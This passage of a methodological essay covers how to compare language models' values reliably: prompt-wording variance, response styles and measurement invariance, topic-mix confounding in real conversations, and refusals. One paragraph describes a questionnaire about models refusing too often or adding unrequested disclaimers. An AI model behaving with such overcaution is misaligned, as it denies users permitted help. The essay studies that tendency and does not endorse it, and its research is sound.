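- s²(res), for everything else, including random variation between runs.

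The item, wording and item×wording parts drop out because they move every model's score equally. With nq items and np wordings, the reliability of the ranking is

s²(m) / [ s²(m) + s²(mq)/nq + s²(mp)/np + s²(res)/(nq·np) ]

The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook *AI Measurement Science* gives the same formula, with raters in place of wordings. Reliability is roughly the correlation we would expect between the models' scores in this study and their scores in a repeat with new items and wordings.

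For example, if the four variances are 0.04, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.30, then with 20 items and one wording the denominator is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.06 + 0.015 = 0.125 and reliability is 0.32. With ten wordings, the denominator falls to 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.006 + 0.0015 = 0.0575 and reliability rises to 0.70.

| Design | Answers per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 items, one wording | 20 | 0.32 |
| 20 items, a different wording for each | 20 | 0.59 |
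| 200 items, one wording | 200 | 0.39 |
| 20 items, ten wordings | 200 | 0.70 |
| 200 items, ten wordings | 2,000 | 0.85 |

Using ten times as many items barely improves reliability if they all share one wording, because the model×wording variance, s²(mp) = 0.06, is not reduced. Giving each item a different wording nearly doubles reliability without requiring more queries, provided that every model gets the same combinations. The wording effects then partly cancel across items, so s²(mp) is divided by 20. Writing a separate set of paraphrases for each item has the same advantage, but placing a single opening phrase before all 62 propositions of the Political Compass does not.

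Repeating the same prompt doesn't solve the problem either. In data that Kishore simulated, language models rated 120 short texts. Agreement between repeated runs of one prompt on one model was 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is full agreement. But reliability was only 0.74 when Kishore counted the choice of prompt and model as possible sources of error. Five runs of the same prompt raised it to 0.78, while four runs spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

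The formula also treats s²(mq) as error, which makes sense if the 20 items are a sample and the researcher only wants each model's general lean. But if A is more favourable to road charges and B to speed cameras, that may be a real value difference on those issues. A researcher who cares about exactly these 20 issues can count the term as signal, which adds its 0.01 to the numerator as well. Reliability is then 0.40 with one wording and 0.87 with ten. A single average can still hide such differences. Qwen's unusual answers about Chinese politics would almost disappear in an average over 212 issues, so results for each issue are worth reporting alongside the average.

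The formula applies only when every model gets the same items and wordings. If someone compares published scores from two studies that used different prompts, the ordinary effect of wording no longer cancels and the error is larger. The variances are also hard to estimate from a few wordings. In Kishore's simulation, which had four, the estimated variance between prompts was 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. A consistent bias also looks like signal. For example, if a scorer always favours long answers, a model that writes at length will reliably rank higher.

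### What happens when researchers leave wording out

Most evaluations report an error margin based only on the number of questions, if they report one at all. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) showed in simulations that the resulting intervals miss the true value more often as a test gets longer, because the margin shrinks while the error from the choice of prompt and judge stays the same. In the worked example, using one wording leaves an error in each model's score with a standard deviation of √0.06 ≈ 0.24, however many questions there are. This is larger than the standard deviation between the models themselves, which is 0.20.

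Messing then measured the sources of variance in several real tasks. When language models rated political ideology on a numerical scale, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 49% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that included the missing sources of variance. In some tasks, though, little of the variance came from wording. In a test of whether chatbot replies were safe, three judges read 141 items under five wordings of the instructions. Wording accounted for about 4% of the variance, and disagreement between judges over particular items accounted for 44%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, wording accounted for less than 1%.

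These shares are much smaller than the effects on political questionnaires might suggest, but the tasks and wordings differed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the wordings as close rephrasings of one instruction, and Messing calls the resulting estimates a lower bound because different researchers would probably write more varied prompts. The practical advice is to run a small pilot before paying for a full study. A pilot with 30 items, three wordings and five repeats takes 450 calls to a model.

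Unmeasured variance also allows selective reporting. Messing simulated a developer who tries ten configurations and publishes the best, and found an expected gain of 0.26 points on a five-point scale with no real improvement. Someone who wanted to show that a rival's model is biased could search through wordings in the same way.

### When two wordings ask different questions

All of these calculations assume that the wordings are interchangeable. Messing treats them as random draws from a population because a benchmark could just as well have used other phrasings, and the aim is to estimate the average over all of them. This requires *conditional exchangeability*, which roughly means that before seeing the results, nobody has a reason to expect one wording to push answers in a particular direction. The model also assumes that the effects are independent and normally distributed, and that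 interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

"Should people have to pay just to drive to work?" fails the first condition as a paraphrase of the congestion charge question, because anyone could guess that it will reduce support. In Messing's simulations, projections of a design's precision stayed within 2% when some wordings were up to eight times as variable as others, but this result doesn't cover wordings that change the question.

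Averaging over such wordings can hide a real value difference. Suppose half of the versions mention clean air and the other half mention the cost to commuters. Model A supports the charge in 90% of its answers to the clean-air versions and 30% to the commuter versions, while model B supports it in 60% of its answers to each. Both average 60%, so the comparison shows no difference, even though A's support, unlike B's, depends heavily on which consideration the question mentions. The variance model would count this difference as error, in the model×wording term.

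Researchers usually have people check that the versions of a question are equivalent. Kishore recommends that two experts confirm this before any data collection. Checking beforehand matters because a researcher who drops versions after seeing that they change the answers would remove the effect under study. Moore and colleagues rejected only about 0.5% of the English paraphrases they checked. At that rate, roughly 2% of questions with five paraphrases would have a faulty one.

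But a reader who checks for changed meaning may not notice a change in emphasis. Most readers would probably accept the swap of "perspective" for "perceives" that changed Mistral 7B's position on the Political Compass. The check is even harder when the question is vague. *Prompt Stability Scoring* reports low stability where the concept being measured is unclear, perhaps because each paraphrase gives the concept a different meaning.

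Opposed pairs can also fail when the two questions are not strict opposites. In VAL-Bench's sweatshop pair, for example, sweatshops could harm their workers and still help a poor country's economy grow. A model that accepted both claims would not necessarily be contradicting itself, but a judge might rate its answers as conflicting.

To test whether a shift in emphasis changed a model's answers, a researcher can write several versions of the question with each emphasis. If model A answers favourably whenever a version mentions clean air and unfavourably whenever it mentions commuters, the emphasis explains the change. If its answers vary just as much among versions with the same emphasis, incidental wording is the better explanation.

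Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, also keep such choices separate by listing many defensible prompts and calculating how much of the variance comes from each choice, such as the framing or the persona. They applied this method to six models and three questions from a 2024 survey of American voters. In the congestion charge example, it would show that A is more favourable than B under one framing and less favourable under the other.

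## Does the same questionnaire score mean the same thing in two models?

Differences in response style, rather than values, can make two models score differently on identically worded questions. A *response style* is a habit of answering that does not depend on the question's content. The best-known example in people is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with any statement.

Suppose a model rates two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): "The city should charge drivers to enter its centre" and "Drivers should be able to enter the city centre for free". It gives both a 5, so its answers don't reveal a stance on the charge. A researcher who used only the first statement would record strong support for the charge, and one who used only the second would record strong opposition. A researcher who used both would usually flip the second rating, so that 5 becomes 1, and take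 the average. The result is 3, which looks like a moderate position.

### When two scores are comparable

Psychologists call a questionnaire *measurement invariant* if each item relates to the underlying trait in the same way in every group they compare. The simplest version of this relationship is

X = a + bW + e

where X is the rating, W is the trait (here, support for the charge) and e is random noise. The intercept a moves ratings up or down whatever the trait is, and the loading b is how much the rating rises when the trait rises by one point. A gap in X between two models shows a gap in W only if a and b are the same in both.

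Suppose models A and B have the same support, W = 3.5, and the same loading, b = 1, but the intercept a is 1 for A and 0 for B. A's average rating is then 4.5 and B's is 3.5. This one-point gap comes entirely from the intercepts and reflects no difference in support.

Unequal loadings cause a different error. Suppose a third model, C, has a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, and compare it with B:

| True support W | B's rating | C's rating |
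|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

C looks more moderate than B whichever side they take, although they agree in every row.

A weaker form of invariance, which psychologists call metric invariance, requires only that the loadings be equal. In that case, a researcher can't compare the models' levels of support. The researcher can still compare how much each model's support changes, for example when a prompt gives it new information, as long as the prompt doesn't change the intercept *a*.

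This is hard to test because estimating a and b requires many respondents with different traits, and a model is arguably a single respondent. Some researchers treat a collection of models as the population. Others have one model play many personas, but that shows how the model imitates people, which may differ from how it answers by default.

### The evidence that models fail the test

In an early study, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) compared the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to a 50-item personality questionnaire with those of about a million people. To measure the tendency to agree with items regardless of content, they flipped the ratings of reverse-worded items, then subtracted the average for those items from the average for the others. A consistent respondent scores about 0, and a program that always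 strongly agrees scores 4. People averaged close to 0, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. GPT-4's score was higher than 89% of people's, which is unusual but within the human range.

On a second questionnaire, human answers fall into five clean groups of items, one for each of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion. None of the three models reproduced this pattern, even when playing personas. All three are now badly out of date, but the objection extends beyond them. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI and develop tests designed for it. They compare current practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, which may produce a reading even though the robot has no pulse.

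Their more practical argument is that the usual comparisons can hardly count against the claim that a model has a personality. Average human scores on personality questionnaires are often near the midpoint of the scale. A model that gives the same answer to every item also scores near the midpoint once half of the items are reverse-scored, so it looks human. If a model scores elsewhere, a researcher can say that it has a different personality.

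The largest recent test is by Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They gave 56 models 29 scales and tasks that measure personality or attitudes to risk. Their method separates trait from response style by using items worded in opposite directions. If F is a model's average rating of the forward items, R is its average rating of the reverse items before flipping, and the scale runs from 1 to 5 with b = 1, then

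F = W + a and R = 6 − W + a

so W = 3 + (F − R)/2 and a = (F + R)/2 − 3. In the earlier example, A would have F = 4.5 and R = 3.5, and B would have F = 3.5 and R = 2.5. The formulas give W = 3.5 for both, and the false gap disappears.

Across a group, F and R will be negatively correlated if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively correlated if they differ mainly in response style. In a sample of 20,993 people, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the Big Five traits. Among the models it ranged from +0.61 to +0.81. Meyer and colleagues calculate that response style accounts for 81 to 90% of the systematic variation between models on these traits, compared with 9 to 16% between people.

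Five of the models gave the same rating to every item, but removing them did not change the sign of any correlation. Removing reverse items that contain a negation, which models sometimes misread, did not change any sign either. Some models favored the high end of the scale and others the low end, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the habit. This may be why Tjuatja and colleagues, whose work *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites, found that models do not show human-like biases such as acquiescence.

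A consistent response style can also make a bad questionnaire look reliable. Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 if the scores on a scale's items rise and fall together. The models' alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 on scales with few or no reverse-worded items, which would normally count as very good, but the agreement between items fell to about zero on balanced scales.

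These results don't transfer directly to values, because Meyer and colleagues used no value questionnaires. Most of their models were also fairly small, as 46 of the 56 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models had about half as much response bias as the open ones, though still more than the average person. Also, the 81 to 90% is a share of the differences between models, so if developers train their models towards similar personalities, even a mild response style will account for most of the differences that remain. This is still a problem for anyone comparing models, because they are trying to interpret those differences.

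Some habits affect only certain kinds of items. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, values and well-being. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and found that a single component explained 47.1% of the variance in these scores. They call it the Pinocchio dimension, because models at one end agree more readily with statements about feelings, bodily sensations and other inner experiences. Models at the other end tend to favour socially desirable statements. Human ratings of the items on these two properties and others explained only 22% of the variation in how strongly items were linked to the component.

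A model's reluctance to claim feelings could easily distort a comparison of values. A model that avoids claiming to feel pleasure would get a low hedonism score on a statement such as "Enjoying life's pleasures is important to me", even if it regularly encouraged users to enjoy themselves. Closely related models can differ a lot in this respect. On a component that ranged from −10.3 to 8.1, GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.3.

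Some evidence suggests that loadings are unequal too. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), 37 models answered 68 survey items as if they were particular Lithuanian employees whose real answers were known. The ratings of a simulated employee had a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for a real one. A smaller b would compress ratings this way, but so would milder opinions. On a work engagement questionnaire, ten of the models matched the human grouping of items no better than chance. The experiment tested how well models imitate people, so it is only indirect evidence about the values models express by default.

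### Remedies and what each one leaves in place

**Reverse-worded items** remove a but not the loading b, as the formulas above show. The half-difference between F and R equals b(W − 3), so a model with b = 0.5 will still look half as far from neutral as it really is. The reversed statement also has to be a true opposite, as with the paired questions in VAL-Bench. Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier option: keep the statements and reverse the answer scale on half of them. Nobody has tested this yet, though reversing the scale on all of them did not help.

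**Forced choice** asks which of two statements fits better, so a model can't agree with both. But if one statement sounds nicer, a model can easily pick it to make a good impression. To reduce this problem, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) built 30 pairs of almost equally desirable personality statements in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. Nine models answered as 50 invented people with known personalities, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. Trying to impress shifted the scores a lot with ordinary ratings but much less with the matched pairs, whose scores still largely reflected the intended personalities.

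If each forced choice gives one point to either security or self-direction, every model ends up with the same total, so a model that strongly favours both values can get the same scores as one that is almost indifferent to both. Okada and colleagues avoid this with a statistical model that estimates the appeal of each statement separately. For Schwartz's values, losing this information about strength may be acceptable, since their ranking matters most. But a forced choice can also produce a preference that the model would not express in free text, as Röttger and colleagues found with the Political Compass Test.

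**Within-model centring** subtracts a model's average rating across all items from each of its scores. Schwartz recommends this for his own questionnaires. Suppose model A rates security 5, self-direction 4 and power 3, while model B rates them 4, 3 and 2. Centring gives both models +1, 0 and −1. This is correct if A just tends to give higher ratings, but it erases a real difference if A favours all three values more strongly. Each model's centred scores add up to zero, so they have the same drawback as simple forced-choice scores. Centring also assumes that a model's rating habit affects all items equally, which is not true of a model that avoids only statements about feelings.

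**Items written for models** avoid questions about parties, bodies and childhoods, but removing human concepts is evidently not enough to make a questionnaire valid. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about tendencies such as refusing too often or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers formed five factors with alphas of at least 0.93. But direct statements and short scenarios about the same tendency ranked the models in unrelated orders (average correlation −0.07), and the self-reports barely matched the models' behaviour.

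**Anchoring vignettes** measure response style directly. Every respondent rates the same described cases, so differences between their ratings show how they use the scale. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), for example, people rated the life satisfaction of fictitious characters with different careers, relationships and health. Researchers do not seem to have used vignettes to compare language models' values yet, but it would be easy to try. They could describe a mayor who backs the congestion charge with some reservations, and have each model rate how strongly the mayor supports it. If A rates the mayor's support 5 and B rates it 4, a 5 from A for its own support means about the same as a 4 from B.

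This works only if both models understand the description of the mayor in the same way and each model rates itself on the same scale it uses for the mayor. The second condition is doubtful for language models. Plisiecki and colleagues found that models disagreed less about many items, including some on imagery and empathy, when they answered as a typical human than when they answered as themselves. A model may therefore use the scale quite differently when it rates a described person than when it rates itself.

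### Ranking models without a common scale

Another approach is to check only whether the models' ranking is stable, without comparing their score levels. For *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) wrote 224 short scenarios, each with two reasonable courses of action. The scenarios cover two dimensions from the World Values Survey: sacred against secular values, and obedience against emancipation, which includes autonomy and equality. A model's score is the share of its choices that fall on the secular or emancipative side. There is one scenario for every combination of seven topics, four roles and eight narrower values, so researchers can rank 20 models separately within each topic or role and compare the rankings.

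Models' rankings agreed more than chance would predict under every change that Didenko and colleagues tested, but their scores changed a lot. Models chose the secular or emancipative option 57% of the time when acting as an agent and 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour. Didenko and colleagues therefore reject measurement invariance across conditions and claim only that the order is stable. That stability varied by dimension and by model. The average correlation between rankings in different roles was 0.65 for emancipation and 0.35 for secular values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both dimensions, while a smaller model, T-lite, ranged from 4th to 19th on emancipation.

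A stable ranking of models also does not rule out a response style. The options always appeared in the same order. An automated check could identify the secular or emancipative option in 141 items, and that option came second in 129 of them. Suppose a model would choose it 60% of the time on content alone, but picks the second option regardless of content in a fifth of cases. If those 141 items are typical, the model would score about 66%. It would get a similar boost in every role, topic and language, so its rank could be both stable and wrong. A pilot found no substantial order effects, but its sample size and results have not survived. Presenting each item in both orders would settle the question, but would require twice as many presentations.

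### Is strict invariance too much to ask?

Questionnaires given to people often fail the same test. Didenko and colleagues describe a long dispute over this in cross-cultural research. Christian Welzel, who created the index behind GYROval's emancipation dimension, is among those who argue that requiring strict invariance is too restrictive when comparing countries. Meuleman and colleagues reply that ignoring violations distorts the conclusions. Sokolov found that only the part of Welzel's index about issues such as abortion is invariant across countries. One argument for still comparing models is that if researchers can learn something from comparing Sweden with Nigeria despite this problem, they should also be able to learn something from comparing Claude with Gemini.

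The reply is partly right, because a violation matters only if it is large enough to produce the observed gap. Suppose b is equal in both models and reverse-worded items show that response styles shift ratings by at most 0.3 points in either direction. Then style can create a false gap of at most 0.6. Style alone could not explain a gap of 1.5 between two models. It could explain a gap of 0.4, so we could not tell from that gap which model scores higher on the trait.

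But the comparison with countries also makes models' scores look more reliable than they are. A national average covers a thousand or more people, whose individual answering habits partly cancel, leaving mainly the habits they share. Asking one model the same question a thousand times doesn't cancel its habits, because they affect every answer in the same way.

### Placing models on a map of human values

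*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the most ambitious comparison of models with people, relies heavily on invariance. The study gave 106 models 242 items from the World Values Survey, each in 625 contexts that varied economic conditions, social norms, risk and hierarchy, or about 150,000 queries per model. Each item counts as +1, −1 or 0 towards each of Schwartz's ten values, with the same weights for the models and for about 95,000 human respondents. The study then places the models on a map determined by the human data.

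Most leading models were close together, at or beyond the edge of the human population. Closed models were on average 0.98 from the human mean, while the average distance between humans was 0.53. About 92% of the gap between models and national groups came from a shift in the average answer, and the rest came from differences in spread. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have values, which form a narrow, idealised core.

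The distances show that models answer these questions differently from people. Reading them as distances in values assumes that a and b are the same in people and in every model, because a different a would also shift the average. The positive and negative weights cancel this shift only if they balance. For example, if a value has 20 positive items and 5 negative ones, a model that rates everything 0.5 points too high will gain 0.5 × (20 − 5)/25 = 0.3 points per item.

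The narrowness of the core is even harder to interpret. The human spread on the map comes from differences between people, while a model's spread comes from one model answering in different contexts. A single person who answered the survey 625 times might also show a narrow spread compared with a whole country. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that surveys designed for people may miss features of models' values and recommend developing methods specifically for models.

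Their data would allow a direct test of the response-style explanation. A researcher could place each model on the map twice, once using only the positively weighted items and once using only the negatively weighted ones. A habit of giving high ratings would shift the model in opposite directions in the two placements, while a real difference in values should put it in roughly the same place both times.

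## How can a difference in topics be kept from passing as a difference in values?

A researcher who writes the questions can put the same ones to every model. In real use, people ask what they like, and different models have different users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations on Claude.ai, notes that its results might not carry over to other companies' assistants, because other models would respond differently to identical requests and because they attract different groups of people.

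Suppose a researcher collects real conversations with models A and B and counts how many answers express autonomy. Both models express it in 60% of answers to requests for advice and in 10% of answers about coding. But advice makes up 70% of A's traffic and only 30% of B's, with coding making up the rest. The overall rates are then

A: 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

B: 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%

A seems to favour autonomy much more than B, although the models behave identically on both topics.

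### Splitting the gap

Demographers have the same problem when they compare death rates, because a country with many old people will have more deaths even if its people are just as healthy at every age. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa published what is now the standard solution, which Mori, Sugano and colleagues (2011), in *A Note on the Decomposition Technique of Economic Indices*, cite under its original name, "components of a difference between two rates". Let w(t) be the share of a model's conversations that are about topic t, and r(t) the rate at which the model expresses the value on that topic. The gap between the overall rates R is

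R_A − R_B = Σ [w_A(t) − w_B(t)] · [r_A(t) + r_B(t)]/2 + Σ [r_A(t) − r_B(t)] · [w_A(t) + w_B(t)]/2

The first sum is the topic-mix part, and the second is the within-topic part. Averaging the two models' figures treats both models the same way and makes the parts add up exactly to the gap. In the example, the topic-mix part is 0.4 × 60% − 0.4 × 10% = 20 points, the whole gap, so the within-topic part is 0.

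The two parts can also have opposite signs. If B expressed autonomy in 70% of its advice answers and 20% of its coding answers, it would be ten points above A on both topics, but its overall rate would be 35%, ten points below A's. The topic-mix part would be +20 points and the within-topic part −10, so the raw comparison would give the wrong direction for the within-topic difference.

### What real conversations with Claude show

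*Values in the Wild*, by Huang and colleagues, is the main early study of values in real use. It started with 700,000 Claude.ai conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A smaller Claude model removed the 56% with mainly factual answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each remaining conversation and listed the values Claude had endorsed, introduced or implied, naming each in one to four words. This produced 3,307 different values, with an average of four mentions per conversation.

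Across 80 conversations, human reviewers judged the extracted values accurate in 98.8% of cases. They were checking a list the model had already made, so two people working independently would probably have agreed less often.

To measure how values varied with the task, Huang and colleagues compared the number of times a value appeared in a task with the number expected if values and tasks were unrelated, then divided the difference by its standard error. "Creative collaboration" scored 20.73 for writing science fiction, far above the 4.33 they required because they were testing thousands of values. Even "transparency", the value that varied least between tasks, had a standard deviation across tasks 1.23 times its mean. So the mix of topics can affect the overall rate of practically any value.

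Some of this variation comes from what the user asked for. When Claude writes a prayer on request, the method may record "religious devotion", and the reviewers found it unclear whether to attribute that value to Claude. Claude also tends to express the values its users express. "Professionalism" appeared in 23% of all the subjective conversations, but in 69% of those where the user had expressed it too. Two models can therefore get the same topics and still differ in the values recorded, because their users make different requests or express different values.

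An appendix compares Claude 3 Opus with two Sonnet models. Opus was an older model that fewer people were using by then, and they used it for a very different mix of tasks. The most common was writing academic papers (17.2%), then creative writing (15.3%). The researchers also classified how Claude responded to the user's values, from strong support to strong resistance, which included refusals.

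| Conversations | Response | Mostly 3.5 Sonnet | 3.7 Sonnet | 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjective | Strong support | 27.8% | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| All subjective | Strong resistance | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Creative writing | Strong support | 40.2% | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| Creative writing | Strong resistance | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Software development | Strong support | 12.5% | 15.6% | 10.2% |
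| Software development | Strong resistance | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Overall, Opus strongly resisted users' values at least three times as often as either Sonnet model. But in both tasks the researchers matched, it did so less often than either. Opus must have strongly resisted more than 9.5% of the time in its other tasks, on average, and the published figures don't show how the Sonnet models responded in those tasks. Opus's overall lead in strong support remained in creative writing but reversed in software development. Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus's more "values-laden" tendencies persist after controlling for task. This is true of support in creative writing, but it is too broad as a summary of the table.

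The same figures allow a rough Kitagawa decomposition. Users expressed no clear values in 35.7% of the conversations with 3.5 Sonnet but in only 19.1% of those with Opus, and Claude can't support or resist values that nobody has expressed. This difference in the users' messages accounts for about 8 points of the 16-point gap in strong support. It accounts for only 1.4 points of the 6.5-point gap in strong resistance, leaving 5.1 points as an apparent difference between the models. Those 5.1 points still include differences in task, so they can't be counted as a difference in values.

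Privacy protections limited how much further the study could go. The researchers saw only totals and could relate just one feature at a time to each model. They had to match tasks by the names of broad clusters, which the software had generated separately for each sample. The Opus sample also had only 9,218 subjective conversations, so the zero for software development may reflect its small size.

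### Making the topics equal

The simplest remedy is to ask every model the same questions, instead of comparing the answers that users happened to get. The questions can still be realistic. *More Is Not More* (2026) took 100 open-ended questions that allow several reasonable positions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and gave them all to seven chat models from seven providers. This removes any difference between the models in the mix of topics, what users want and how they write.

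The drawback is that the result depends on which questions the researcher picks, since Khan and colleagues found that agreement on a few issues does not predict agreement on others. A fixed set of opening questions also misses anything that emerges later in a conversation.

If a researcher has only real conversations to work with, **reweighting** is the usual choice. It keeps each model's rate on each topic but averages the rates using one common mix, w*(t):

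adjusted rate = Σ w*(t) · r(t)

With a half-and-half mix, both models in the original example score 35%. Applying the same mix to both models works if the conversations within a topic are comparable and each model has enough of them. The choice of mix can change which model scores higher. Suppose that A expresses autonomy in 60% of advice answers and 10% of coding answers, while B does so in 50% and 20%. A leads by 45% to 41% if the mix is 70% advice, but B leads by 29% to 25% if it is 30% advice.

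Getting enough data is hard because questions that involve values are rare in ordinary use. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) classified 10,000 opening requests from WildChat. Only 92 asked for advice, and 23 of those involved a clear conflict between values. If two models each had 92 advice answers and expressed autonomy in about 60% of them, the gap between them would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A true gap of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. Reweighting increases the standard error further if the common mix gives a lot of weight to a topic with few conversations.

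**Matching** means pairing each of A's conversations with a similar one of B's and comparing the answers within each pair. Conversations can be matched on topic and on other features, such as the language, the length of the request and the values the user expressed. The method assumes that nothing else relevant differs between the paired requests. Conversations without a match drop out, so the result covers only the kinds of requests that both models receive.

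A researcher should match conversations on what the user wrote before the model replied. Suppose model A's blunt answers lead users to defend their choices. If the researcher matches on everything users said, A's conversations will be paired with ones in which users were defensive with model B for some other reason, and the comparison will miss part of the effect of A's bluntness.

### A larger comparison in 2026

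In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* applied several of these ideas to 309,815 subjective conversations. The sample was split equally, with about 5,000 conversations for each pairing of a model (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7) with one of the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, so differences in the languages people use with each model can't affect the comparison. However, English makes up only a twentieth of the sample, so the average does not describe a typical conversation.

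The researchers grouped the 3,307 values from the earlier study into 339 and had Claude mark each one as present or absent. They then controlled statistically for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, and reduced the labels to four axes. On the axis from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 was 0.24 towards caution. Sonnet 4.6 also leaned towards warmth (0.17) and Opus 4.7 towards explaining in depth (0.23).

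Anthropic describes these differences as small compared with the variation between conversations. If positions on the axis follow a normal distribution, a gap of 0.38 standard deviations means that a random answer from Opus 4.7 would be more cautious than a random one from Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were the same.

This is better evidence of a value difference than the raw rates from 2025, but some doubts remain. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the four axes cover only about 15% of the variation left after the controls, and that Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under study, assigned the labels. The profiles match Anthropic's own descriptions of the models, which is reassuring but not an independent check. Controlling for users' values has the same potential problem as matching on the whole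 conversation, because users may express some of those values in response to the model.

Both studies cover only Claude models. Comparing Claude with ChatGPT or Gemini on real conversations would need matching data from several companies, and the users of different companies' models probably differ more than the users of two Claude models do.

### Coarse labels and missing topics

All of these adjustments depend on the topic labels. Suppose "advice" includes career questions, where both models express autonomy 80% of the time, and health questions, where both do so 40% of the time. If half of A's advice requests are about careers, its rate for advice is 60%. If only a quarter of B's are, its rate is 50%. Kitagawa's formula would put this ten-point gap in the within-topic part, although both models express autonomy at the same rate on each kind of question.

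A researcher can check for remaining differences in topic by repeating the analysis with narrower topics. If the within-topic part of the difference between models keeps shrinking, some of it probably still comes from topic. But narrower topics contain fewer conversations, so the rates become noisier and some topics will have no data for one of the models.

Privacy rules create more gaps. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says its analysis tool drops any cluster, or overlap between clusters, with too few users. In three outside studies, Anthropic also redacted or removed clusters that covered about 3 to 4% of conversations, including descriptions of how people got around its safeguards. A model is especially likely to resist a user in conversations like those, so these gaps aren't random.

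The labels are also Claude's interpretations. Anthropic warns that if a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will supply one even without evidence. For example, it might infer from a request for book recommendations that someone dislikes running. Giving Claude a "not applicable" option reduces this problem.

Reweighting cannot supply B's rate on a topic if B has no conversations about it. If that topic makes up 20% of the common mix, B's adjusted rate could lie anywhere in a 20-point range, because its rate on the topic could be anything from 0 to 100%. The researcher can report that range or compare the models only on topics that both have discussed. If B is still available, asking it questions on the missing topic is usually better than either.

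### When an average hides the differences

An average across topics can mislead even when the data on every topic are perfect. In the reweighting example, A is ten points higher on advice and B is ten points higher on coding, so a half-and-half mix gives both models 35%. The within-topic part is zero only because two real differences cancel. The average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, is ten points.

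*CIVICS* (Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of how much results vary by issue. The researchers collected 699 statements in five languages about immigration, disability rights, LGBTQI rights, social welfare and surrogacy from governments, news agencies, campaign groups and other organisations. Five chat models, all long superseded, had to judge whether each statement was true and explain why. A separate run of one of these models, Command-R, rated how far each answer agreed with the statement.

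*CIVICS* found that the models usually endorsed statements about LGBTQI rights, while most rejected statements about immigration. Responses varied most on immigration, for prompts in Turkish and Italian. A single agreement score for each model would have hidden this pattern.

Statements on the same topic can also take opposite sides. One statement, from the German far-right party AfD, called for an end to the "legal and social privilege" of Turkish citizens in Germany. Command-R called it false, Gemma called it inappropriate and Llama called it true. Rejecting such a statement does not mean rejecting immigration, so a researcher has to record which side each statement takes before averaging the responses. Some disagreements had causes other than values. Command-R agreed with a statement about who is a child's legal parent after surrogacy and Mistral did not, apparently because their answers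 were based on different countries' laws.

A topic-by-topic profile is therefore better than an average when the gaps change direction between topics, or when people disagree about how much each topic should count. It is also more useful to someone who plans to use a model for one purpose, such as giving career advice. If A scores higher than B on every topic, an average is a fair summary, because A's average will be higher with any mix of topics that is the same for both models.

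Profiles need more data and produce more false alarms. A comparison of two identical models on 20 topics, with the usual 5% threshold, will show a significant difference on one topic on average. Huang and colleagues set their threshold at 4.33 standard errors for this reason. Some newer methods aim to choose questions that divide the models, which makes a fair summary even harder because those questions no longer represent the topic.

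### Refusals

A model that declines to answer some questions changes the mix of topics in its answers. If B refuses everything about immigration, its average covers only the other topics. Refusals within a topic cause a similar problem, because the questions a model answers may differ from the ones it declines.

Suppose models A and B get the same 100 questions, each about a proposal to limit traffic. A answers all of them and supports 70 of the proposals. B answers 60 and supports 45, which is 75% of its answers, so it looks slightly more favourable than A. But B's support across all 100 proposals could be anywhere from 45%, if it would have opposed every proposal it declined to discuss, to 85%, if it would have supported them all. We therefore can't tell from these answers which model is more favourable.

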